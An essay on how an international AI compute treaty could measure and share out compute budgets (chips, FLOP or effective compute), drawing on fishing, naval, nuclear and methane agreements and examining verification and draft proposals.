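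Sharing has its own incentive problem, since companies may invest less in methods that they have to give away. A delay before they had to share would preserve some of the reward. The bigger drawback is that the two countries together now have 300 units of effective compute, as the table's last row shows, twice as many as under equal effective shares. That matters a lot if the treaty exists because powerful AI is dangerous.

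### Having enough

*Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) summarises Frankfurt's view that what matters morally is whether people have enough, which doesn't depend on what others have. He therefore rejected the search for something to equalise. Enough means a standard of reasonable contentment, which varies with a person's aims and circumstances.

For compute, the idea would support a minimum instead of an equal share. A minimum in FLOP would soon be out of date. If a useful model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train this year and methods improve 3× a year, the same model will take 10^24 FLOP next year. A minimum in effective compute would keep its meaning longer, though only for countries that can get the new methods.

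Rawls's international theory also contains a kind of minimum. Kamminga explains that peoples have a duty to assist others whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government. This duty probably wouldn't entitle a country to train its own models, since plenty of countries govern themselves decently without doing so. It might support access to someone else's model for running schools or collecting taxes.

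Frankfurt's critics think that he neglects people who are badly off compared with others. States raise a more specific difficulty, because what counts as enough for defence depends on what rivals have. A country can judge whether its hospitals are good enough without comparing them with its neighbour's, but it can't judge its protection against cyberattacks that way. Rawls assumes that the parties to a system of justice are similar enough in power that none of them can dominate the rest. A minimum share for each country wouldn't ensure this.

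### Sharing risk and sharing opportunity

A compute budget can limit the danger that each country's AI creates for everyone, or it can share out the opportunity to benefit from AI. The unit should track danger in the first case and usefulness in the second, so the right way to count efficiency depends on which purpose the parties have in mind.

If the purpose is to limit danger, it doesn't matter whether a country's efficiency came from luck or hard work. A model that can find ways into other countries' power grids is equally dangerous in both cases. The incentive objection is also much weaker, since governments worried about rapid progress may be glad to weaken the incentive to make dangerous training runs more efficient.

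This seems to favour effective compute, but only for setting the total. One country in the table received 75 units of FLOP because its methods were poor. If it learned its rival's methods, its effective compute would jump from 75 to 225 while the rival's stayed at 75. Methods have tended to reach other developers within months, so it would be cautious to calculate every country's effective compute using the best methods that country might soon acquire. Every country would then have the same multiplier, so a budget meant to limit danger could set shares in physical units and lower the total as methods improve.

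How a country uses its share also matters. One run of 10^26 FLOP and a thousand runs of 10^23 FLOP count the same in a yearly total, but the large run is much more likely to produce a model with dangerous new abilities. The small runs might produce a thousand useful models for particular crops, diseases or languages.

If the purpose is to share opportunity, many countries would get more from inference than from training. If the UN's members split 10^27 FLOP a year equally, none could pre-train a model like Llama 3 405B with one year's share. But a country of ten million people could use its share to run that model and give each person about 1,700 tokens a day. A share restricted to training would be of very little use to a country with no AI developers.

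Efficiency can also differ between dangerous and useful tasks. Suppose one country's methods are three times as efficient as its neighbour's on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but no more efficient on a test of answering questions in the languages its people speak. If the two countries divided their FLOP to equalise effective compute, the first country would receive 25% of the FLOP under the vulnerability test and 50% under the language test.

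The parties couldn't completely separate the two purposes. The chips used to answer a clinic's questions can also run agents that break into computers, and a model that helps design medicines may also help design toxins. But a government that cares mainly about danger and one that cares mainly about opportunity will want different units, even if both act in good faith.

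## What do fishing, arms and carbon limits show about the choice of unit?

Governments have already set shared limits on fishing, warships, nuclear missiles and greenhouse gases. The unit chosen for each limit affected who gained and what people built next.

### Fishing days and catching power

A fisheries authority can limit either how much fish boats catch or how much effort they put into fishing. Effort limits count boats, engine power or days at sea, much as a compute budget might count chips or FLOP. These limits weaken as boats get better at finding and catching fish, which fisheries managers call effort creep.

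Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies in 2019 and found that technology such as GPS and fish-finders had raised boats' catching power by about 2% a year. At that rate, ten boats have the fishing power of 20 a generation later, according to their University of British Columbia announcement. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* uses an average of 3.5%, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. Suppose two countries, one with an industrial fleet and the other with a small-scale fleet, started with equal catching power and a fixed number of fishing days. At those rates, the small-scale fleet would have 67% of their combined catching power after 20 years.

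The European Union measures its fleets by tonnage and engine power. The campaign group Oceana reports in *Reform of EU fleet management strongly needed to effectively tackle overcapacity* that both fell by 29% between 1992 and 2008, while technology added an estimated 14% to capacity. Together these figures imply a 19% fall in catching power. But *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* (Eigaard, 2010) reproduces a European Commission estimate that assumes efficiency gains of 3% a year. At that rate, catching power would have risen by 14% over the same period, even though the fleet shrank.

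EU auditors concluded in 2011 that the definitions of capacity no longer reflected boats' ability to catch fish and that the ceilings did not really restrict fleets (MercoPress, 2011). The European Commission (2013) accepted that a fleet could stay within its ceilings and still be too large for the available fish.

Boat owners also respond to the choice of unit. Eigaard notes that the boats leaving a fleet are often the oldest and least efficient, so a 29% cut in engine power removes less than 29% of the catching power. When the Faroe Islands switched from catch limits to effort limits, the pair trawlers' catch of saithe per day rose by 50%. Their owners had replaced old vessels with modern ones of the same official capacity, which could tow their nets faster and for longer.

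A limit on fishing days doesn't always lead to creep, however. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of Pacific island countries, divide a yearly total of fishing days among themselves and sell them to tuna companies. Hamer and Teears (2026), in *Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery*, found no clear rise since 2008 in how often boats set their nets each day or in the catch per set. The catch per set around floating objects rose between 1990 and about 2007, mostly before the limit on days, as crews adopted drifting rafts with satellite buoys. Better technology could have kept catches steady since then while the number of fish declined, but this is less likely, at least for skipjack, because the latest assessment found a fairly stable stock.

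Hamer and Teears also found that crews increasingly recorded searching for fish as travelling, which doesn't count as fishing effort. Hamer and Teears had to estimate fishing days from satellite tracking instead of logbooks. Developers with a training compute budget would have a similar reason to record training as inference.

A limit on the catch avoids much of this, because a boat with better equipment reaches its quota sooner. But scientists often use catch rates to estimate how many fish are left. If catching power rises 2% a year, the stock can fall by 18% in ten years while the catch per day stays the same. If scientists don't correct for this, the authority may set the quota too high.

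Effort limits can still help if the cuts are large enough. The EU reduced trawling effort in the western Mediterranean by 40% between 2020 and 2024, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)322* (2024), and added catch limits for two shrimp species in 2022. A Council of the EU document reports that fishing had reached the sustainable rate for four of the 14 assessed stocks and was close to it for five more. But fishing pressure in the region is still about 1.6 times the sustainable level, according to Oceana (2025).

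Creep is a much worse problem for compute than for fishing. A fleet whose catching power grew 3.5% a year would need about 15 years to make up for a 40% cut in effort. Developers whose methods improved 3× a year could make up for a 40% cut in FLOP in less than six months. They could also copy a better algorithm to every chip for almost nothing, whereas boat owners have to buy new equipment for each boat.

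Regulators can't replace a compute limit with the equivalent of a catch limit either. Inspectors can weigh fish at a port, but there is no agreed way to measure what AI systems can do.

### Warships by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy in tons of standard displacement. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, defines this as the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, because they could build ships with a longer range without using more of their allowance.

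The treaty's eventual limits on capital ships, mainly battleships, were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, saw an advantage in accepting limits because the Americans would have to reduce their fleet too. The treaty also barred new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands held by the three largest naval powers. This made Japan's 60% of the American tonnage worth more near Japan, where American ships would be far from a well-equipped base.

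A ton of new battleship was worth more than a ton of old, but the negotiators didn't adjust the unit for this. They listed the ships each country could keep and made exceptions. Britain had no battleships under construction, so the treaty let it build two, totalling 70,000 tons, to make up for its fleet's lower quality, according to the history blog Naval Gazing (2018). In return, Britain had to scrap four old ships totalling 91,500 tons. Its fleet would still be about 6% heavier than the American one.

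Even the starting figures weren't fully comparable, because completed ships kept the tonnage ratings their own governments had given them. The treaty also let countries add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each old ship. For each of the three largest navies, the total allowance came to about a tenth of its capital-ship tonnage.

The treaty's biggest gap was in smaller ships. It set no total for warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, and navies built cruisers up to both limits. In 1929 the American diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed a "yardstick" that would adjust a cruiser's tonnage for its age and guns, but the governments never agreed on a formula. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), they postponed new capital ships until after 1936. For cruisers,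 the United States, Britain and Japan accepted separate tonnage totals according to gun size.

Gibson's yardstick is the closest naval equivalent of effective compute, since both multiply a physical quantity by a factor for quality. The governments failed to agree on the factor for cruisers, even though a cruiser's age and gun size were easy to establish. A training method is harder to inspect, and its value changes with the amount of compute. If a treaty exempted clusters below a certain size, countries would probably build many just below it, as they did with cruisers.

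Quality changed more slowly in navies than it does in AI. A country generally could not replace a capital ship until it was 20 years old, and a navy that obtained a rival's plans still had to build the ship. A list of permitted ships could therefore remain a reasonable guide to naval strength for years. A developer can use a new training method on its existing chips in its next run, so a similar list of chips would be a much worse guide to what a country could do with them.

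### Missiles with several warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers each had for long-range nuclear missiles, counting both silos on land and tubes in submarines. The United States had 1,054 on land and 656 at sea, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618 and 740, or 38% more in total. The Americans accepted the difference partly because they had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and partly because they led in fitting a single missile with several warheads that could each hit a separate target.

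The agreement didn't limit those warheads. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon typically carried about ten. By the late 1970s, the United States had 550 Minuteman III launchers and 496 Poseidon launchers. These 1,046 launchers could hold about 6,600 warheads, but they would have counted the same toward the limit if each had held only one.

The Soviet Union then developed multiple warheads too, and its missiles were larger. It had 308 silos for its heaviest type, the SS-18, and each missile could carry up to ten warheads, for a maximum of 3,080. The American lead in technology had made the unequal launcher totals easier to accept, but the Soviet Union kept its extra launchers as that lead shrank.

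Later treaties moved closer to counting warheads. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, set the same limit on each side's total of missile launchers and bombers, with a lower limit on those with multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, whatever a particular missile carried. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it carried many bombs. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It counted the actual number on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead.

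A country that accepts fewer chips or FLOP because it has better methods takes the same risk the Americans took in 1972, since its rival could copy the methods and keep the larger allowance. The Soviet Union needed years to design, test and install its new missiles, but AI methods have often reached other developers within months.

The arms treaties' later solution is harder to copy because inspectors can't count a model's capabilities the way they could count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. A compute treaty could imitate START I by assigning a fixed efficiency gain to each published method. But a missile can carry only a limited number of warheads, while the gain from a method depends on the size of the run and the other methods a developer uses. Developers could also use methods that weren't on the list.

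### Converting methane into carbon dioxide

Countries that share a limit on greenhouse gases must decide how much methane counts as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The usual conversion, GWP100, compares the effects of the two gases over 100 years and counts a tonne of methane as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But methane lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere, so steady emissions mostly maintain the warming they have already caused. Carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so steady emissions keep adding to warming.

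Climate scientists developed another conversion, GWP*, to reflect this. Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on 'Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics'*, give the formula for methane as:

**Carbon dioxide equivalent = 112 × emissions now − 105 × emissions 20 years ago**

Three sources each emit one tonne of methane a year. The first has done so for decades and counts as 7 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year (112 − 105). The second is new and counts as 112 tonnes a year for its first 20 years. The third has just halved its emissions from two tonnes and counts as −98 tonnes a year for 20 years. Under GWP100, all three count as 28 tonnes a year.

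In *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, Rogelj and Schleussner (2019) calculated how an earlier version of GWP* would change the figures for countries' methane emissions per person in 2015.

| Country | GWP100 (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | GWP* (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Russia | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
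| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Fiji | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Under GWP*, Australia goes from emitting four times as much per person as China to having negative emissions, which it could in principle use to offset its carbon dioxide. Rogelj and Schleussner call this "grandfathering", because each country's past emissions become its starting point and a country that has long emitted a lot can continue with little penalty. They argue that this puts most developing countries at a disadvantage, but their own figures are more mixed, since India and Fiji also do better.

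They also tried starting every country from an equal share per person instead of its own past emissions. New Zealand's methane then counted up to 40 times as much as under ordinary GWP*. The choice of starting point therefore mattered more than the switch from GWP100 to GWP*, which changed New Zealand's figure by a factor of nine.

Cain and colleagues reply that a conversion formula doesn't determine what governments should do. A country can use GWP* to calculate its effect on temperature and still decide to undo some of its past warming. They add that GWP100 can be unfair too, because it overstates the effect of a long-established methane source about fourfold and understates the effect of a new source, over its first 20 years, about fourfold. They also question some of the calculations. Rogelj and Schleussner's *Reply to Comment* (2021) disputes several of these points.

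Cain and colleagues are right that a formula doesn't set a target, but changing the formula can make a weaker target look sufficient. In October 2025, New Zealand lowered its 2050 target for cuts in livestock and waste methane from 24–47% to 14–24%. Dwyer (2025) reports in *Q&A* that the new target was in line with a "no additional warming" approach, which rests on the same idea as GWP*. The country's Climate Change Commission had recommended 35–47%. No country had formally adopted GWP* itself by then.

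In May 2026, a group of 42 scientists and other experts warned against misuse of these approaches, according to University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026). Agriland's *Scientists express 'concern' about 'misuse of new approaches to methane'* quotes their objection that such targets penalise countries with low emissions "who need space to develop". Myles Allen, one of the scientists behind GWP*, had said in The Irish Times' *Scientists accuse Ireland and New Zealand of using accounting trick* (2025) that governments, not scientists, must decide whether farmers should undo past warming.

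An effective-compute budget could repeat the grandfathering problem if it measured each country's efficiency against that country's own past. Suppose a leader's methods are three times as efficient as a follower's when the treaty begins. Both would start with a multiplier of 1, so the leader's existing advantage wouldn't count. If the follower then caught up, its multiplier would rise to 3 while the leader's stayed at 1. Under a rule of equal effective shares, the leader would get 75% of the FLOP, even though their methods were now identical. Measuring both countries against a common reference algorithm would avoid this.

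Climate negotiators can compare gases by their effect on global temperature, an advantage AI negotiators would lack. Dwyer found little dispute about the science behind GWP*, and Rogelj himself accepts it as a good way to translate methane into warming. The two sides still disagreed about fairness, so a reliable measure of AI capability probably wouldn't end the argument over shares either.

Allen, Cain, Rogelj and Schleussner did agree on how to report the gases. In *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* (Allen, Peters and colleagues, 2022), all four ask governments to show the two kinds of gas separately, so that anyone can apply their preferred conversion. Parties to a compute treaty could likewise report physical FLOP and estimated efficiency gains separately, but they would still need to choose a unit for the limit itself.

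## Which unit could be verified and kept up to date?

A shared budget only works if each country can check that the others keep to it. Inspectors could verify chips fairly well, FLOP less well and efficiency hardly at all. But as methods improve, the same limit on chips or FLOP allows more capable models, so the units that are easiest to verify also go out of date.

### What inspectors could observe

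TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so an authority could start with its shipments and use sales records to trace the chips to the data centres that install them, before any inspection. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would compare the register with what they found on site. Similarly, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have required approved data centre operators to account for their chips at each site every February and August.

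Small sites are harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Missing small sites matters less for a national total than for a ban. If inspectors missed ten clusters of 100 chips in a country with a million chips, their total would be 0.1% too low.

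Inspectors can also use a register to calculate the maximum FLOP a site could perform. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year with 16-bit numbers, or 6 × 10^27 with 8-bit ones. To find out how many operations the chips actually performed, and for what purpose, inspectors need chip-hours and a description of each workload. They can check these records against the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match.

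The United Nations advisers think it is possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute between training and inference. But power meters and network monitors can't show what a chip is calculating. Mechanisms inside the chips might, but the advisers report that expert opinion ranges from those who think these would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to those who think they are impossible.

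To verify efficiency, inspectors could read a developer's training code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a site. This rule protects a dataset better than it protects an idea, which an inspector can remember.

The other way is to test the finished model and compare it with the reference algorithm. The UN advisers describe a hardware feature, confidential computing, that would let a developer and an evaluator run this test while keeping the model and the test questions private. They warn that the feature probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state.

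Even an honest test gives only a rough estimate. On the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an error of 0.1 in one model's score, equivalent to about four months of progress in methods, changes its estimated gain by a factor of 1.8. Inspectors could therefore estimate a true gain of 3 as anything from 1.7 to 5.4. If a country with that true gain shared a budget equally, in effective compute, with a country whose gain was 1, it would receive between 16% and 38% of the physical FLOP instead of the correct 25%.

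### What countries would want to report

Under equal effective shares, a country benefits if others underestimate its methods. Suppose each country is allowed 12 × 10^26 effective FLOP, and one country's methods make each real operation worth 3 effective ones. If it reports this gain accurately, it may run 4 × 10^26 real operations. If inspectors settle on a gain of 2, it may run 6 × 10^26, which gives it 18 × 10^26 effective FLOP. Its rivals would want inspectors to settle on a gain of 4, which would limit it to 3 × 10^26 real operations.

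Other rules would change the incentive:

- If the treaty measured each country against its own starting level, a country would want a high figure at the start and a low one later.
- If everyone's cap fell with the average reported progress, all of them would want low figures.
- If the treaty paid countries for sharing their methods, the owner of a method would want a high figure for it.

Companies raising money also want to report high efficiency gains, because investors like to hear that training is cheap. A government could therefore argue for a low gain while its leading developer advertises a high one.

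Countries would have reasons to understate their chips and FLOP too, but inspectors can check those declarations against sales records or electricity meter readings.

### Two draft agreements

The two best-known drafts set one limit on training runs for everybody rather than dividing a budget between countries, but they still have to choose units and deal with efficiency gains.

The treaty Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. It defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with numbers of fewer bits, so on a literal reading much of it would not count. Miotti and Wasil expect dangerous systems to need less compute over time, partly because people will find better ways of prompting them, so the treaty would require the parties to review the upper threshold at least once a year and would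 later let a new agency adjust both thresholds. The treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" but doesn't restrict it, and gives no formula for changing the thresholds.

Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the total.

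The proposal also sets a limit in chips. Any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The chip limit therefore makes the FLOP limit easier to enforce, because inspectors don't have to count operations on small clusters.

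Better training methods would undermine both limits. If training efficiency tripled every year, those 16 chips could match today's two-year run in eight months after one year of progress, and in 27 days after three years. Scher and colleagues conclude that no tolerable inspection system would keep working for more than a few years of such progress. They would restrict research that reduces the compute needed to train general-purpose AI, as well as research into faster AI chips and alternatives to machine learning. Monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list.

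If these restrictions worked, they would largely remove the difference between FLOP and effective compute. Everyone would train with similar methods, so equal FLOP would give roughly equal results. Inspectors could also observe efficiency because they would see every developer's code, which would end most trade secrecy.

The obvious objection is that governments would have to police ideas. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, which seems few enough to track, but tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach. Barnett's catalogue supports this, since eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied.

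Another objection is that the limits are too low. Sixteen H100s would need 75 years to pre-train Llama 3 405B, which has not caused a catastrophe. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* replies that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and that the limits need a margin for progress made before the agreement takes effect. That margin is already shrinking. If methods have improved 3× to 10× in the year since the proposal appeared, a run of 10^24 FLOP can now do what took 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 then. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor the 16-chip limit reliably.

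The fairness problem gets less attention. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so the countries with the best models would keep them and nobody else could train one as good. This is grandfathering, which is also at issue in the dispute over methane, although open-weight models would reduce the unfairness.

### Lowering the cap by a formula

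The parties could instead let research continue and tighten the cap to match. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, effective compute stays constant when the physical limit after t years is:

**cap ÷ g^t**

But nobody knows g to within a factor of ten. The table applies the formula to a cap of 10^24 FLOP for three years, using growth rates from the range Epoch AI considers plausible. The last column assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

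| Yearly efficiency growth | Divide the cap by | Cap after three years | Time to reach it on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 years |
| 3× | 27 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 years |
| 10× | 1,000 | 10^21 FLOP | 29 days |
| 50× | 125,000 | 8 × 10^18 FLOP | 6 hours |

At 2×, inspectors would still be looking for clusters of chips, but at 50× they would have to supervise anyone with a single H100. Indexing the limit on unmonitored hardware is even less practical. After three years at 10× a year, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to 0.016 of an H100, or 16 trillion operations per second, which a gaming graphics card can reach.

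An error in the assumed growth rate also compounds each year. If methods improve 3× a year but the formula assumes 10×, everyone's effective compute falls by 97% in three years. If methods improve 10× a year but the formula assumes 3×, it grows 37-fold over the same period. Past growth rates may be too high once a treaty limits experiments.

Even a perfect estimate for the leader would be wrong for other countries. The next table shows how much effective compute three countries have after three years if each starts with one unit. The leader's methods improve 3× a year. The second country relies on published methods, which improve 2× a year, and the third receives no new methods.

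| What the cap follows | Leader | Country using published methods | Country with no new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's progress (divide by 27) | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Published progress (divide by 8) | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Nothing (cap unchanged) | 27 | 8 | 1.0 |

The index in the first row holds the most capable country's effective compute constant, but cuts the second country's by 70% and the third's by 96%. The second row is fairer to the country that uses published methods, but lets the leader more than triple its effective compute. No single index can hold the leader's effective compute constant without reducing the others', because the countries are improving at different rates. A country that follows the leader at a fixed lag does better, since its methods improve just as fast and the falling cap puts it at no extra disadvantage.

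### Regular reviews

Reviews replace a forecast with a measurement, so errors don't build up over years, but the cap still loosens between reviews. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow tenfold between annual reviews but only 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. Miotti and Wasil's annual conference looks too infrequent unless progress is near the bottom of the range.

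Scher and colleagues allow for faster changes. The head of their technical body could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The council, initially the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so either country could restore the looser limit by withholding its approval. The parties could instead have the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless they agreed to stop it, but then either country could insist on a cut that the evidence didn't support.

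Their draft also gives reviewers a way to measure how efficient training methods have become. The technical body could test models from declared runs, where it already knows the FLOP and has seen the code. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches one that took 3 × 10^23 a year earlier, training methods have become three times as efficient. This is probably the most reliable way to track efficiency, although it would miss methods that developers had not yet used in a declared run.

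### The Diffusion Rule's moving threshold

The United States has already written a rule, the Diffusion Rule, that ties a FLOP threshold to a measure of capability. Besides setting chip quotas, it restricted exports of the parameters of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models because their parameters were already public.

The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than needed to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that this threshold could rise as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence.

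Models made by further training an open-weight model had a separate threshold. They stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

This threshold moves in the opposite direction from an indexed cap, because the rule was meant to protect an American lead over what anyone could download. But a treaty could use the same calculation to lower a limit. The parties would choose a level of capability, work out how many operations the best published methods need to reach it, and set the cap there, without having to forecast g.

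The calculation depends on whose methods it assumes. A developer whose secret methods are twice as efficient as the published ones could reach the chosen level with half the cap and use the rest to go well beyond it. The tests would also have to be chosen with more care than BIS took. Its rule refers to an "aggregate" of benchmarks in one place and an "average" in another, and leaves companies to classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

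Nobody found out how well this would work, because the government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically said what would happen to the controls on model parameters.

### Sharing or licensing the methods

Indexing is unfair mainly because some countries don't have the methods that justify the cut. A treaty could address that by requiring developers to license new methods to every party. The approved list in Scher and colleagues' draft could then work as a shared library. Once every country could use a method, the parties would measure its gain and lower everyone's cap by that factor, so no country would lose effective compute.

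This would also simplify verification, because inspectors would only have to check whether a run used methods on the list instead of estimating how efficient a whole country is.

Developers would want some reward for sharing new methods. The treaty could let them wait before sharing, but this would put other countries further behind when progress is fast. With a six-month delay, a leader would stay 1.7 times as efficient as the others if efficiency grew 3× a year, and 3.2 times if it grew 10×. Methods have usually reached Chinese developers within months, so sharing after a long delay would do little for China. The treaty could instead reward inventors with a higher FLOP cap. If a new method made compute 1.5 times as effective, the treaty could divide everyone else's cap by 1.5 and the inventor's by 1.4, leaving the inventor with 7% more effective compute.

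Countries would still differ in how efficiently they use compute, even if companies licensed their methods. A licence doesn't supply the engineers needed to apply a method, and a method that helps only in very large runs would be little use to a country with a small allowance. Better data may account for much of the progress in efficiency, and a company can't license private or copyrighted text as freely as an optimiser. The American government would also be unlikely to make its companies hand over their methods, since it objects strongly to Chinese developers learning even from the outputs of American models.

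Scher and colleagues would instead forbid the parties to publish, teach or share banned research. If the main danger is training that takes little compute, a shared library increases that danger, because a country could leave the treaty and keep the methods.

### Limits on tested capability

MIRI says it would rather limit capability than FLOP, but it may be too late to contain a dangerous model by the time anyone can test it. Its agreement uses tests as an additional check, allowing inspectors to ask for copies of a model during training and pause the run if they find worrying abilities.

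A common ceiling on test results would do part of what effective compute is meant to do. If an efficient country reached the ceiling after 3 × 10^23 FLOP and a less efficient one after 10^24 FLOP, both would stop with models that scored the same on that test, and nobody would need to calculate a multiplier. The efficient country would have compute left over, but could use it only for inference or for models below the ceiling.

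Capability is hard to divide. Two countries can split 10^26 FLOP in any proportion, but it isn't clear what half of a model's ability to write software would be. A capability limit therefore works as a ceiling for everyone, not as a budget to allocate by population or need.

A model's test results can also change after it has passed. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at an important test, so inspectors would have to keep testing models they had already approved. Countries would want their models to score low under a ceiling, just as they would want low efficiency figures under a budget in effective compute.

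### Separate limits for training and inference

A treaty could also use different units for different work, for example FLOP for training and installed computing power for inference. This suits what inspectors can see, because a training run has a beginning, an end and a total FLOP count, while an inference service runs all the time. A country with 100,000 H100s might declare 20,000 for training and 80,000 for inference. At 40% utilisation, the training chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

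The parties could also apply any efficiency multiplier only to the training budget, so that better training methods wouldn't reduce a country's allowance for inference.

Inspectors would have to make sure that the 80,000 chips were used only for inference. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of the connections between the chips, because 2025 training methods need much faster communication than inference does. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as one or the other, but their draft counts it as training.

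An inference limit would go out of date too. Some methods let the same chips generate text several times faster, so 80,000 H100s would serve more people or run more agents each year.

The agents are the larger difficulty. Scher and colleagues put no general limit on inference with existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building more powerful ones. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. An inspector can confirm that a chip is running an existing model, but would find it much harder to tell whether the model is answering a patient's question or looking for a more efficient way to train its successor.
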